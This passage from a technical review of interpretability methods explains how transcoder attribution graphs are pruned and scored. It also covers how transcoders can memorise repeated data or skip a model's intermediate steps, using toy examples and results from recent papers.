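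Another approach replaces the attention layers with sparse, more readable units, as transcoders do for MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports an experiment with such units, called Lorsa, in a two-layer transformer. Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the induction circuit that is missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph, although the model was too weak to show much else. By April 2026, anyone could generate graphs with Lorsa nodes for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa node, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends.

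These tools are new, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still said that the field lacks ways to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Lorsa units are also trained to imitate the model, so they could learn spurious correlations of their own.

### Pruning and grouping

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, researchers first estimate each node's influence on the output. They drop the signs of the edges and divide each by the total entering the same target:

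Â(t,s) = |A(s→t)| / Σ_u |A(u→t)|

Every target's incoming shares now add up to 1. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding up all paths of every length gives

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entry B(t,s) is the total influence of node s on node t.

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and, by default, keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For another acronym, they show how the size of the graph depends on the node threshold. The completeness score (formula below) measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

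| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning favours a few strong features over many weak ones. At the default setting, it could remove all of forty features that each have 0.5% of the influence, although together they account for 20%. If the model classifies a review using dozens of small cues and the transcoder also has one strong feature for the director's name, pruning will make the name look more important than it is.

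Even 55 nodes are a lot to read, so researchers group related features into supernodes. In the first acronym graph, three features fire on "Digital", each for a different case or context of the word. All three promote the same later features, and only the initial D matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one node. To compute the edge between two supernodes, they take the input that each feature in the target supernode receives from the features in the source supernode, then calculate a weighted average across the target's features.

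Grouping compensates for features that are narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fires on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. But a supernode's label can conceal what its members respond to. The group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. The grouping also depends on the claim the researchers want to illustrate, so a reader who sees only the supernodes can't tell whether another grouping would have suggested a different mechanism. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that forms the groups automatically, which would at least make the choice repeatable.

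### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues give explicit formulas for both. The replacement score is the share of the output's total influence that starts at the tokens of the prompt:

Replacement = Σ_e B(t,e)

where t is the output and e runs over the prompt's tokens. Every path that reaches the output starts at either a token or an error node, so the rest of the influence, up to 1, starts at error nodes.

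The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. For each feature and for the output, let f_v be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by influence on the output:

Completeness = Σ_v B(t,v) f_v / Σ_v B(t,v)

The output itself counts with a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one token, one feature f, one output and two error nodes. The output takes 0.6 of its input from f, 0.2 from the token and 0.2 from the later error node. The feature takes 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the earlier error node. Four paths lead to the output:

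| Path | Influence |
|---|---|
| Token → output | 0.2 |
| Token → f → output | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Later error node → output | 0.2 |
| Earlier error node → f → output | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |

The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and takes 0.8 of its input from the token and f. The feature has a weight of 0.6, its influence on the output, and takes 0.75 of its input from the token. The score is therefore

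(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.25 / 1.6 ≈ 0.78.

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts all of f's input to the output as explained, even though part of f's own input is unexplained. The gap widens with depth. If every node in a single chain takes 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73, with two features between the token and the output, and 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, with six.

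### Scores for real graphs

The cross-layer example from Ameisen and colleagues is a graph for a single phrase, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. About 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes, even before pruning.

Zhuo and colleagues averaged replacement and completeness scores over 100 prompts for each of four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. Replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617, and completeness scores varied less, from 0.889 to 0.902. The transcoder that scored best on both measures shares one quota of active features among all layers. Draye and colleagues report higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness.

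The difference need not mean that Draye and colleagues trained better transcoders. GPT-2 has 12 layers and Qwen3-8B-Base has 36, so influence can reach error nodes at more layers in Qwen. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts with an easy next token. Pruning and grouping make scores harder to compare too. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that only the features a user has put into groups count toward a grouped subgraph's scores on Neuronpedia. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

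A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the transcoder reproduces the model's outputs better. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predicted probabilities closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. They judge the replacement model as a whole by KL divergence and by how often it picks the same token as the original model, because they think the replacement model should be able to explain the original's behaviour on its own.

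### Why high scores do not settle faithfulness

Both scores fall when more influence comes from error nodes, which are the differences between the real and predicted MLP outputs. If a transcoder predicts every output perfectly, all the error nodes are zero and both scores are 1, whatever features it used. Lange and colleagues built such a case with a small Boolean model whose transcoder reconstructs the outputs perfectly but skips a step in the computation.

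The name feature from the film-review example can get a good score in the same way. The feature writes 0.8 whenever a review names the director, while the MLP layer writes +1 or −1. Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits depends only on this layer, and the feature gets all its input from the name. On a favourable review, the error node supplies the missing 0.2, so the replacement score is 0.8. Nothing in the graph shows that the model was really responding to words like "superb".

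On an unfavourable review that names the director, the error node must add −1.8 to bring the total from 0.8 to −1, and the replacement score drops to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.8), or about 0.31. Only one in ten reviews that name the director is unfavourable, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.31, or about 0.75, which would compare well with the published figures. A researcher could find the problem by scoring the unfavourable reviews separately, but would first have to suspect the name. If no unfavourable review in the data named the director, every graph would get a perfect score.

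A low score is easier to interpret, since it means much of the computation is missing from the graph. The part that remains may still be correct. Ameisen and colleagues found mechanisms that held up under intervention in graphs with many error nodes.

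## Features that memorise the transcoder's training data

A transcoder can reach zero error on an input by memorising the corresponding output. If the same input appears many times in the training data, one feature can learn to recognise it and produce the whole output. Olah produced such a feature in a toy model whose mechanism is known exactly, and called it a datapoint feature.

### The absolute-value experiment

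The original model in the experiment computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It can do this exactly with two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For an input of −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Olah set each input to a random number between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, and to 0 otherwise. He then trained a transcoder to predict the outputs from the inputs. It learned almost exactly the two features per input that the model uses. This worked best with the tanh penalty. With a penalty that keeps growing with a feature's strength, most of the transcoder's spare features became duplicates.

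He then replaced a fraction of the training data with copies of one point, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, …]. The transcoder learned a feature that adds

p · ReLU(s p·x − b)

to the prediction, where p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, s is a scale and b is a threshold. The feature detects p and outputs p.

The absolute-value model does not treat p specially, so this feature is a transcoder artefact. Such a feature can be correct in a transcoder for a language model, because language models very likely memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have features for the data they memorise.

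### One active feature instead of three

With s = 1 and b = 2, the feature is p · ReLU(p·x − 2). At x = p, the inputs sum to 3, so the feature has strength 1 and correctly writes 1 in all three places. At x = [1, 1, 0.5], the inputs sum to 2.5 and the feature writes 0.5 in all three places. The table assumes that no other feature is active. In a trained transcoder, other features could correct some of these errors.

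| First three inputs | Model's output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Olah gives two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorise a point that the model did not. The point must recur in the transcoder's training data, and training must penalise active features. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. A rough calculation suggests why. At the repeated point p, the ordinary solution needs three active features and memorising needs one. If each active feature adds about λ to the loss, memorising p lowers the average loss by about 2λ times p's share of the training data.

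The feature adds very little error on the rest of the data. It fires only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2, and since no input exceeds 1, all three must be positive. If all three are random numbers between −1 and 1, this happens one time in 48. If each input is also zero nine times out of ten, it happens about once in 48,000 ordinary data points. Such a feature would barely change the average prediction error, even though it gives wrong answers near p.

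In the run that Olah examined closely, p made up 5% of the data, a share he chose so that memorisation would be marginal. A datapoint feature still appeared. The repeated point can also distort features that look ordinary. In this run, the transcoder kept features for the three individual inputs but rotated them so that they no longer fired on p. For example, a feature for the first input might have the encoder vector [1, −½, −½]. Its strength is 1 at [1, 0, 0], as it should be, and 0 at p. At [1, 1, 0] its strength is ½, while the model's own neuron has strength 1.

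To measure memorisation, Olah took the vector w that a feature writes at p and compared its size along p with its largest single entry among the first three:

m = ReLU(w·p̂ − max(w₁, w₂, w₃))

Here p̂ is p scaled to length 1. An ordinary feature for the first input writes [1, 0, 0], so m = ReLU(0.58 − 1) = 0. The datapoint feature writes [1, 1, 1], so m = 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. The transcoder's memorisation score is the sum of m over all features. Olah calls the measure crude. It works only because he knew which point he had repeated and which features the model really has, and researchers know neither for a language model.

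### Why small changes expose the fault

At p, the datapoint feature and the original model give the same output, but their outputs respond differently when the input changes. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original model outputs [1.1, 1, 1]. The sum of the inputs becomes 3.1, so the datapoint feature writes [1.1, 1.1, 1.1].

The Jacobian records all such responses. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are

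J_model = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

J_feature = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. The true Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input. In the feature's Jacobian, every output depends on all three inputs, which is false of the model.

Olah also gives a more general reason to compare Jacobians. A layer's mechanism lies in its weights, but different weights can implement the same mechanism. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes neither the mechanism nor the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of one matrix per active neuron, formed from that neuron's output and input weights, so Jacobians across many data points also reflect which neurons are active together.

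### Training the transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. For the datapoint feature at p, the difference has six entries of size 1, so the added loss is 6.

In a language model, computing this directly would be extremely expensive. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 numbers, so the Jacobian of one MLP layer has about 5.3 million entries for every token. Olah instead uses the average, over random vectors v, of

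K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

where K is a constant that depends on how one draws v. The product J v is the change in output when the input moves slightly in the direction v, which is cheap to compute without ever writing out J.

The toy example is small enough to check this by hand. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, K is 1. For v = [1, 1, 1], the model's output changes by [1, 1, 1] and the feature's by [3, 3, 3], a squared difference of 12. For v = [1, 1, −1], the changes are [1, 1, −1] and [1, 1, 1], a squared difference of 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is (24 + 24) / 8 = 6, which matches the direct calculation. Training needs only one or a few random vectors per step because the errors average out over many steps.

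With this term in the loss, the toy transcoder no longer learned the datapoint feature, but the features for the three inputs that make up p were still slightly rotated.

### How a transcoder can game the match

A transcoder can match the Jacobian while keeping the datapoint feature. Olah describes how this can happen through gradient masking, a trick known from research on adversarial attacks. The transcoder learns features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so a penalty on activation strength has little effect on them, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian.

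Suppose the transcoder keeps p · ReLU(p·x − 2) and adds three more features. The first subtracts ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1.99) from the first output, and the other two subtract ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1.99) from the second and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99) from the third. At p, each of these has a strength of 0.01, so the prediction is still nearly perfect at [0.99, 0.99, 0.99]. If x₂ rises slightly, the datapoint feature raises all three outputs, and the new features cancel the rise in the first and third. The combined Jacobian is exactly diagonal even though the transcoder is still memorising p.

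This solution has four active features and the one without memorisation has three, so a penalty that counted active features would be higher for this solution. A penalty proportional to strength and decoder length would be lower for it, at about 1.76 against 3. The tanh penalty is closer to a count, and Olah reports that it helps significantly. But it may not be enough, because with c = 4, the setting that Shabalin and Piotrowski used for their JumpReLU transcoders, each of the three nearly inactive features would add only 0.04λ.

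Olah suggests also penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. In this example, these sizes add up to about 7.2 for the four features and 3 for the honest solution, so the extra penalty would favour the honest one. He doesn't report testing this penalty.

### Why an exact match is the wrong target

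If a real model stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains effects that a good transcoder should leave out. Olah considers a single active feature that the model spreads over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. A small change to the input affects those other things too. He expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, for the feature itself, and nine small ones. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along a set of perpendicular directions.) The transcoder should not reproduce the small ones, because they are noise from storing too much in too few neurons.

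*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats a related kind of superposition, in a network's weights, as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining the whole model.

Suppose the large singular value is 10 and the nine small ones are 3 each. A transcoder that captured the real feature perfectly and ignored the rest would have a Jacobian similarity of 10 / √(100 + 81), or about 0.74. Pushing the similarity closer to 1 would make the transcoder a worse explanation. Nobody knows at what similarity this starts to happen in a real model, since that would require knowing which responses are side effects.

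Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder can match the real MLP layer. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the real layer can respond to changes in many more. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest similarity that any transcoder could reach with the same number of active features as the ones they tested. For comparison, they also kept only the same number of the real MLP layer's most active neurons. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came close to the limit. The limit therefore partly explains the low similarity of about 0.3 that they found for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, but the transcoder still did worse than the same number of neurons could.

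### Evidence from real language models

Olah's experiment shows that memorisation can happen in a setting he built to produce it. No published work appears to have tested Jacobian matching as a training loss for transcoders of a real language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still lists it as a proposed solution. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) adds a Jacobian term to training on language models, but that term makes the connections between an MLP layer's input and output features sparse and doesn't match a target Jacobian.

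*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen et al., July 2025) measured how well the Jacobians of transcoders and an alternative design agreed with the real layer's on the 18-layer research model, without training for agreement. The transcoders' Jacobians agreed less well, and the agreement seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Memorisation could contribute to this, because a larger transcoder has more room for narrow features. The limit on directions can't explain a decline at a constant L0, because that limit depends only on how many features are active. However, the work is a preliminary update and did not look for datapoint features.

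The token that marks the beginning of a sequence is the most exactly repeated input in ordinary training. No earlier tokens can affect the first position, so the residual stream there is identical every time. In sequences of 128 tokens, the marker would make up about 0.8% of the data, well below Olah's 5%, but by his product rule a stronger sparsity penalty could compensate. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports removing these tokens because they made transcoder training less stable, but doesn't attribute the instability to memorisation. Even if a transcoder devoted a feature to the marker, that feature could be faithful, since the model may treat the marker specially too.

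Features for common two-word phrases are closer to the toy example, because one feature for a frequent combination can replace separate features for its parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that each detect one of 1,500 phrases, such as "social security", in Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example, while the best neuron never did. This difference alone doesn't show that the features are artefacts, because a model can represent a phrase through several neurons together.

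Their results for Qwen 3 4B are more suspicious. With a transcoder trained to predict well even when using only part of its dictionary, the top example contained the phrase for 21.7% of phrases, compared with 2.6% for a transcoder trained in the standard way. Both transcoders were for the same language model, and their features separated phrases from near misses about equally well. How specific a phrase feature looks therefore depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

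If repeated text creates datapoint features, they should recur when researchers retrain a transcoder on the same text from different random weights. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred in a second run. Only about 13,000 of the 262,000 matched a single neuron, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching one. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. Some may be faithful combinations of neurons, and others may reflect regularities in the text. To help tell them apart, researchers could edit the text that activates a feature, one part at a time, and compare the feature's response with the real layer's.

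*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a testbed network whose true features are known. The transcoder features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true output directions, against 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder's decoder. The transcoder's match was still far from exact, but it was closer, which the paper attributes to the transcoder having to reproduce what the MLP layer does. So a transcoder's freedom to choose a different mechanism need not make its features worse than a sparse autoencoder's, at least when the data isn't deliberately repeated.

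### The difficulty with cross-layer features

Olah's toy transcoder replaces a single layer, and his proposal doesn't transfer directly to a cross-layer transcoder. The real MLP layer at layer 10 responds to changes in x(10), the residual stream just before it. Features at layers 1 to 9 can supply much of the transcoder's prediction ŷ(10), but only the layer-10 features read x(10). To match the layer's Jacobian, the layer-10 features would therefore have to produce the entire response themselves. This would push the transcoder back towards a per-layer design and undo much of the path shortening that cross-layer features provide.

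Researchers could instead compare how ŷ(10) and the real output respond to a change in x(1). In the original model, that change passes through every attention and MLP layer in between. Olah's argument that the Jacobian identifies a mechanism applies to one layer at a time. Over several layers, two different sequences of steps can have the same overall Jacobian. The Jacobians from layer 1 to layer 10 could therefore match even if a feature skips the model's intermediate steps.

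## Features that skip the model's intermediate steps

A language model may use feature A to compute feature B at one layer, then use B to compute feature C at a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder can skip the second step, because its feature for A can write both B and C. The traced circuit then has edges from A to B and from A to C, but none from B to C. The transcoder can skip this step and still make perfect predictions, even without the repeated data that Olah's datapoint features depend on.

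Georg Lange and three co-authors studied this fault in a one-week research sprint, after noticing that results that looked robust with per-layer transcoders often did not replicate with cross-layer ones. They published *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* as a forum post, and ICML lists it for 2026.

Suppose a director's name in a film review activates a feature for prestige films in the model, and that feature raises the probability of "positive". The traced circuit skips this step and has an edge straight from a feature for the name to "positive". Deleting the name would not expose the error, because the original model's probability of "positive" would fall and the name feature would switch off, just as the circuit predicts. But a researcher who trusted the circuit would not expect a review that mentions a festival prize, and no director, to get the same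 boost from the prestige feature.

### A model with two known steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small model by hand so they would know its mechanism. The model has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The model has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

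e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which reads their outputs:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

With a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both pairs differ and the expression is true:

| Neuron | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| e | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| f | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| g | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| h | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
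| i | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

If d changes to −1, then c and d agree, h drops to 0, and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can stop the second layer from reading e, f, g and h without disturbing anything else. The second layer then computes ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, and the model's output no longer distinguishes true from false. The second step therefore depends on the results of the first, and a faithful circuit has to show both steps.

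### What the transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, even with an average of about one active feature per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it never activated any second-layer features, and first-layer features produced the second layer's output through their second decoder.

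Eight of the first-layer features stayed alive, and they form a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and they set the intermediate and final outputs directly. Each of the other four detects a case in which one XOR is false and sets the corresponding intermediate outputs to zero. The first four have positive decoder weights for the final output, and the other four have negative ones. Only one feature is active when the expression is true, while two or three are active when it is false and their contributions cancel.

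The per-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, but it recovered both steps. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h and activated only on the four true inputs. The per-layer design doesn't guarantee this result. The residual stream still contains a, b, c and d when the second layer reads it, so four second-layer features could have looked up the true combinations directly. A single feature that reads e, f, g and h can replace those four, which may be why training produced the faithful solution.

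A cross-layer transcoder can use fewer active features by skipping the model's second step. A transcoder that copied the model's five neurons would have three active features on each of the 4 true inputs, one on each of the 8 inputs where only one pair differs, and none on the other 4, for an average of (4 × 3 + 8 × 1) / 16 = 1.25. A cross-layer transcoder could instead have 12 first-layer features, one for each combination in which at least one pair differs, each writing everything the model writes for that combination. One feature would be active on 12 of the 16 inputs, for an average of 0.75. A per-layer transcoder could also have one first-layer feature for each of these combinations, but it would still need a second-layer feature active on the 4 true inputs, for an average of 1.

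The cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues examined most closely didn't reach this minimum. It had about two active features per input. The counts above don't apply exactly, because they standardised the outputs, which turned an output of zero into a negative number that the transcoder also had to produce. They also report an L0 of 2 for the per-layer transcoder they examined. These two runs therefore show that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step without losing accuracy, but not that skipping was the sparser solution.

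### One feature or several steps

Letting features write to later layers has a legitimate purpose. As *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) explains, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so two successive layers are almost parallel branches, except that the first can also influence the second. A model with more layers than a computation has steps may spread one step over several layers. This is called cross-layer superposition, and a transcoder should represent the spread-out step as one feature.

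A feature can also stay in the residual stream long after the model has computed it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues give an example in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers and combine to form feature 3, which is present at the last three. With a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, these would appear as 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, when three would be enough. Ameisen and colleagues add that if the residual stream grows from layer to layer, the model has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it legible.

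In the Boolean model, by contrast, the first layer computes intermediate results and the second layer computes something new from them. Lange and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether a later layer transforms what an earlier one wrote or merely adds more of the same. As a simple check, they suggest comparing the directions in which the two layers write. They consider nearly perpendicular directions unambiguous evidence that the computation has separate steps.

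Results from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues make the perpendicularity check look less reliable. They trained a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features describe activations at several layers at once, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Most features' directions were more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. The researchers suggest that MLP layers pass many features on without nonlinear changes, but in a different direction. A feature passed on this way could look like a new step under the check.

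What looks like drift could also be a real step in the model's computation. A crosscoder treats activity at two layers as the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, even if the directions differ. If a model always computes B whenever A is present, the crosscoder may merge the two, and the step from A to B will look like drift. Cutting the link between the layers in the original model, as in the Boolean example, would distinguish drift from a real step better than comparing directions.

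### Why the penalty can favour a skip

Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 1 for each of N layers. The usual sparsity penalty joins these vectors into one and takes its length:

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. Using a separate feature for each layer gives a total length of N. For two layers, the lengths are 1.41 and 2, and for nine layers they are 3 and 9. If the penalty is proportional to length, one feature that writes to many layers therefore gets a smaller penalty than several features that each write to one.

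The tanh in Ameisen and colleagues' penalty increases the advantage for strong features. The table gives the penalty in multiples of λ, assuming all features have the same strength.

| c × strength | One feature, 2 layers | Two features | One feature, 9 layers | Nine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 6.85 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 8.96 |

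Tanh is nearly linear in the top row, where the ratios are close to those for the lengths, and has levelled off in the bottom row.

Summing the decoder lengths across layers, instead of taking the length of the concatenated decoder vector, would remove the √N advantage from a linear penalty. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising change to try. It would matter little for strong features if the penalty uses a tanh, since the tanh is already flat for them. In the online discussion of the study, someone who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 with summed lengths reported little difference in how L0 varied by layer.

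Lindsey and colleagues considered both the joined length and the summed lengths in their 2024 crosscoder note. They used the summed lengths in their experiments, partly so they could compare the loss with that of per-layer autoencoders, but found that the joined length gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features across the model. They also warned that a circuit traced through cross-layer features would probably have a different causal structure from the model's.

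A lookup table usually needs many more features than the steps it replaces. If the Boolean model had to check n pairs instead of two, the faithful solution would need 2n + 1 neurons, while a lookup table would need a feature for each of the 2ⁿ true combinations. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons compared with 1,024 features. The sparsity penalty does not discourage lookup tables because it counts active features, and only one has to be active at a time. The size of the dictionary does limit them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in a real model, which would force the transcoder to learn intermediate steps. The dictionary may still have room for the most common combinations, which a researcher is likely to see often.

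### Where the active features are

If early features do the work of later layers, a cross-layer transcoder should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. For comparison, they trained per-layer transcoders with the same set-up, including a loss summed over all layers.

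In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The number of active features (L0) was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders, which largely rules out that GPT-2's early layers just need more features.

The pattern was different when Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. The number of active features peaked in layer 16. In their JumpReLU version, the average ranged from 1.35 in the layer with the fewest to 28.49 in layer 16. In the version with one quota for all layers, it rose to 14.36 in layer 16 and fell to 0.90 in the last layer. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard that layer was to reconstruct with a fixed quota.

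Zhuo and colleagues still found signs of the shift that Lange and colleagues describe. The first few layers received more features than their difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3. The last layers received very few, even though the fixed-quota version left around 25% of the variance there unexplained. They explain both results by noting that early features can write to later layers. The shift also made reconstruction worse in the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 percentage points compared with a fixed quota.

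The sparsity penalty in the JumpReLU run on Qwen counted active features and ignored decoder length, so a feature could write to more layers without increasing the penalty. If that were enough to push everything into the first layer, it should have happened in this run. One reason it may not be enough is that first-layer features can't read what attention brings in later. The Boolean model has no attention, so its transcoder did not face this limit.

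The difference between the two models could have other causes, such as the number of layers or the amount of training. Zhuo and colleagues also did not train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the profile in Qwen comes from the cross-layer design.

### Attribution by depth

Lange and colleagues then looked at which layers get the credit in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They used the cross-layer transcoder that Hanna and Piotrowski had released and per-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection. One third of their prompts were memorised text such as software licences, one third they had written themselves, and one third were sentences from the internet. They report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the caption of the results figure, and do not explain the difference.

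They took the positive edges in each graph and calculated the share that starts at features up to layer n:

C(n) = Σ_{ℓ≤n} Σ_{e∈E(ℓ)} w_e / Σ_ℓ Σ_{e∈E(ℓ)} w_e

Here E(ℓ) is the set of positive edges from features at layer ℓ, and w_e is the weight of edge e. With per-layer transcoders, C(n) rose roughly linearly with n, so every layer contributed a similar amount. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

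A faithful cross-layer transcoder would also move some credit to early layers. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the same feature, and the output depends on the sum. Per-layer transcoders would have ten features, each with an edge of 1, while a cross-layer transcoder could have one first-layer feature with an edge of 10. The first layer would get 10% of the credit in the per-layer graph and 100% in the cross-layer graph, although neither graph omits a step.

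Still, persistence and amplification would have to be very common to explain why the first two of 26 layers account for nearly everything. It seems unlikely that Gemma computes so little in the other 24. Lange and colleagues call the evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. The evidence also comes from a single cross-layer transcoder that other researchers trained, so training choices may explain part of the result.

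### The MIT licence

The most detailed evidence from a real model concerns one token, the word "sell" in the MIT licence. This standard text accompanies much open-source software and contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" after "or". Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does this from memory alone or also uses its general knowledge of English.

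In the per-layer graph, Lange and colleagues found two groups of late features that together raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. One group promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more present-tense verbs, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". This second group gets its input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. They interpret the graph as showing general grammar with some memorised corrections.

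The cross-layer graph instead looks like pure memorisation. It too has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that fires on the commas in the list, but these get most of their input from features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues searched the cross-layer circuits for this prompt and found no counterpart to the present-tense-verb features.

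They tested whether those features represent something general. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired where expected on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. If the features had no preference for lists, all 11 activations would land on lists by chance about once in 14,000 tries. But the features missed nine lists, so they probably respond to something narrower than their label.

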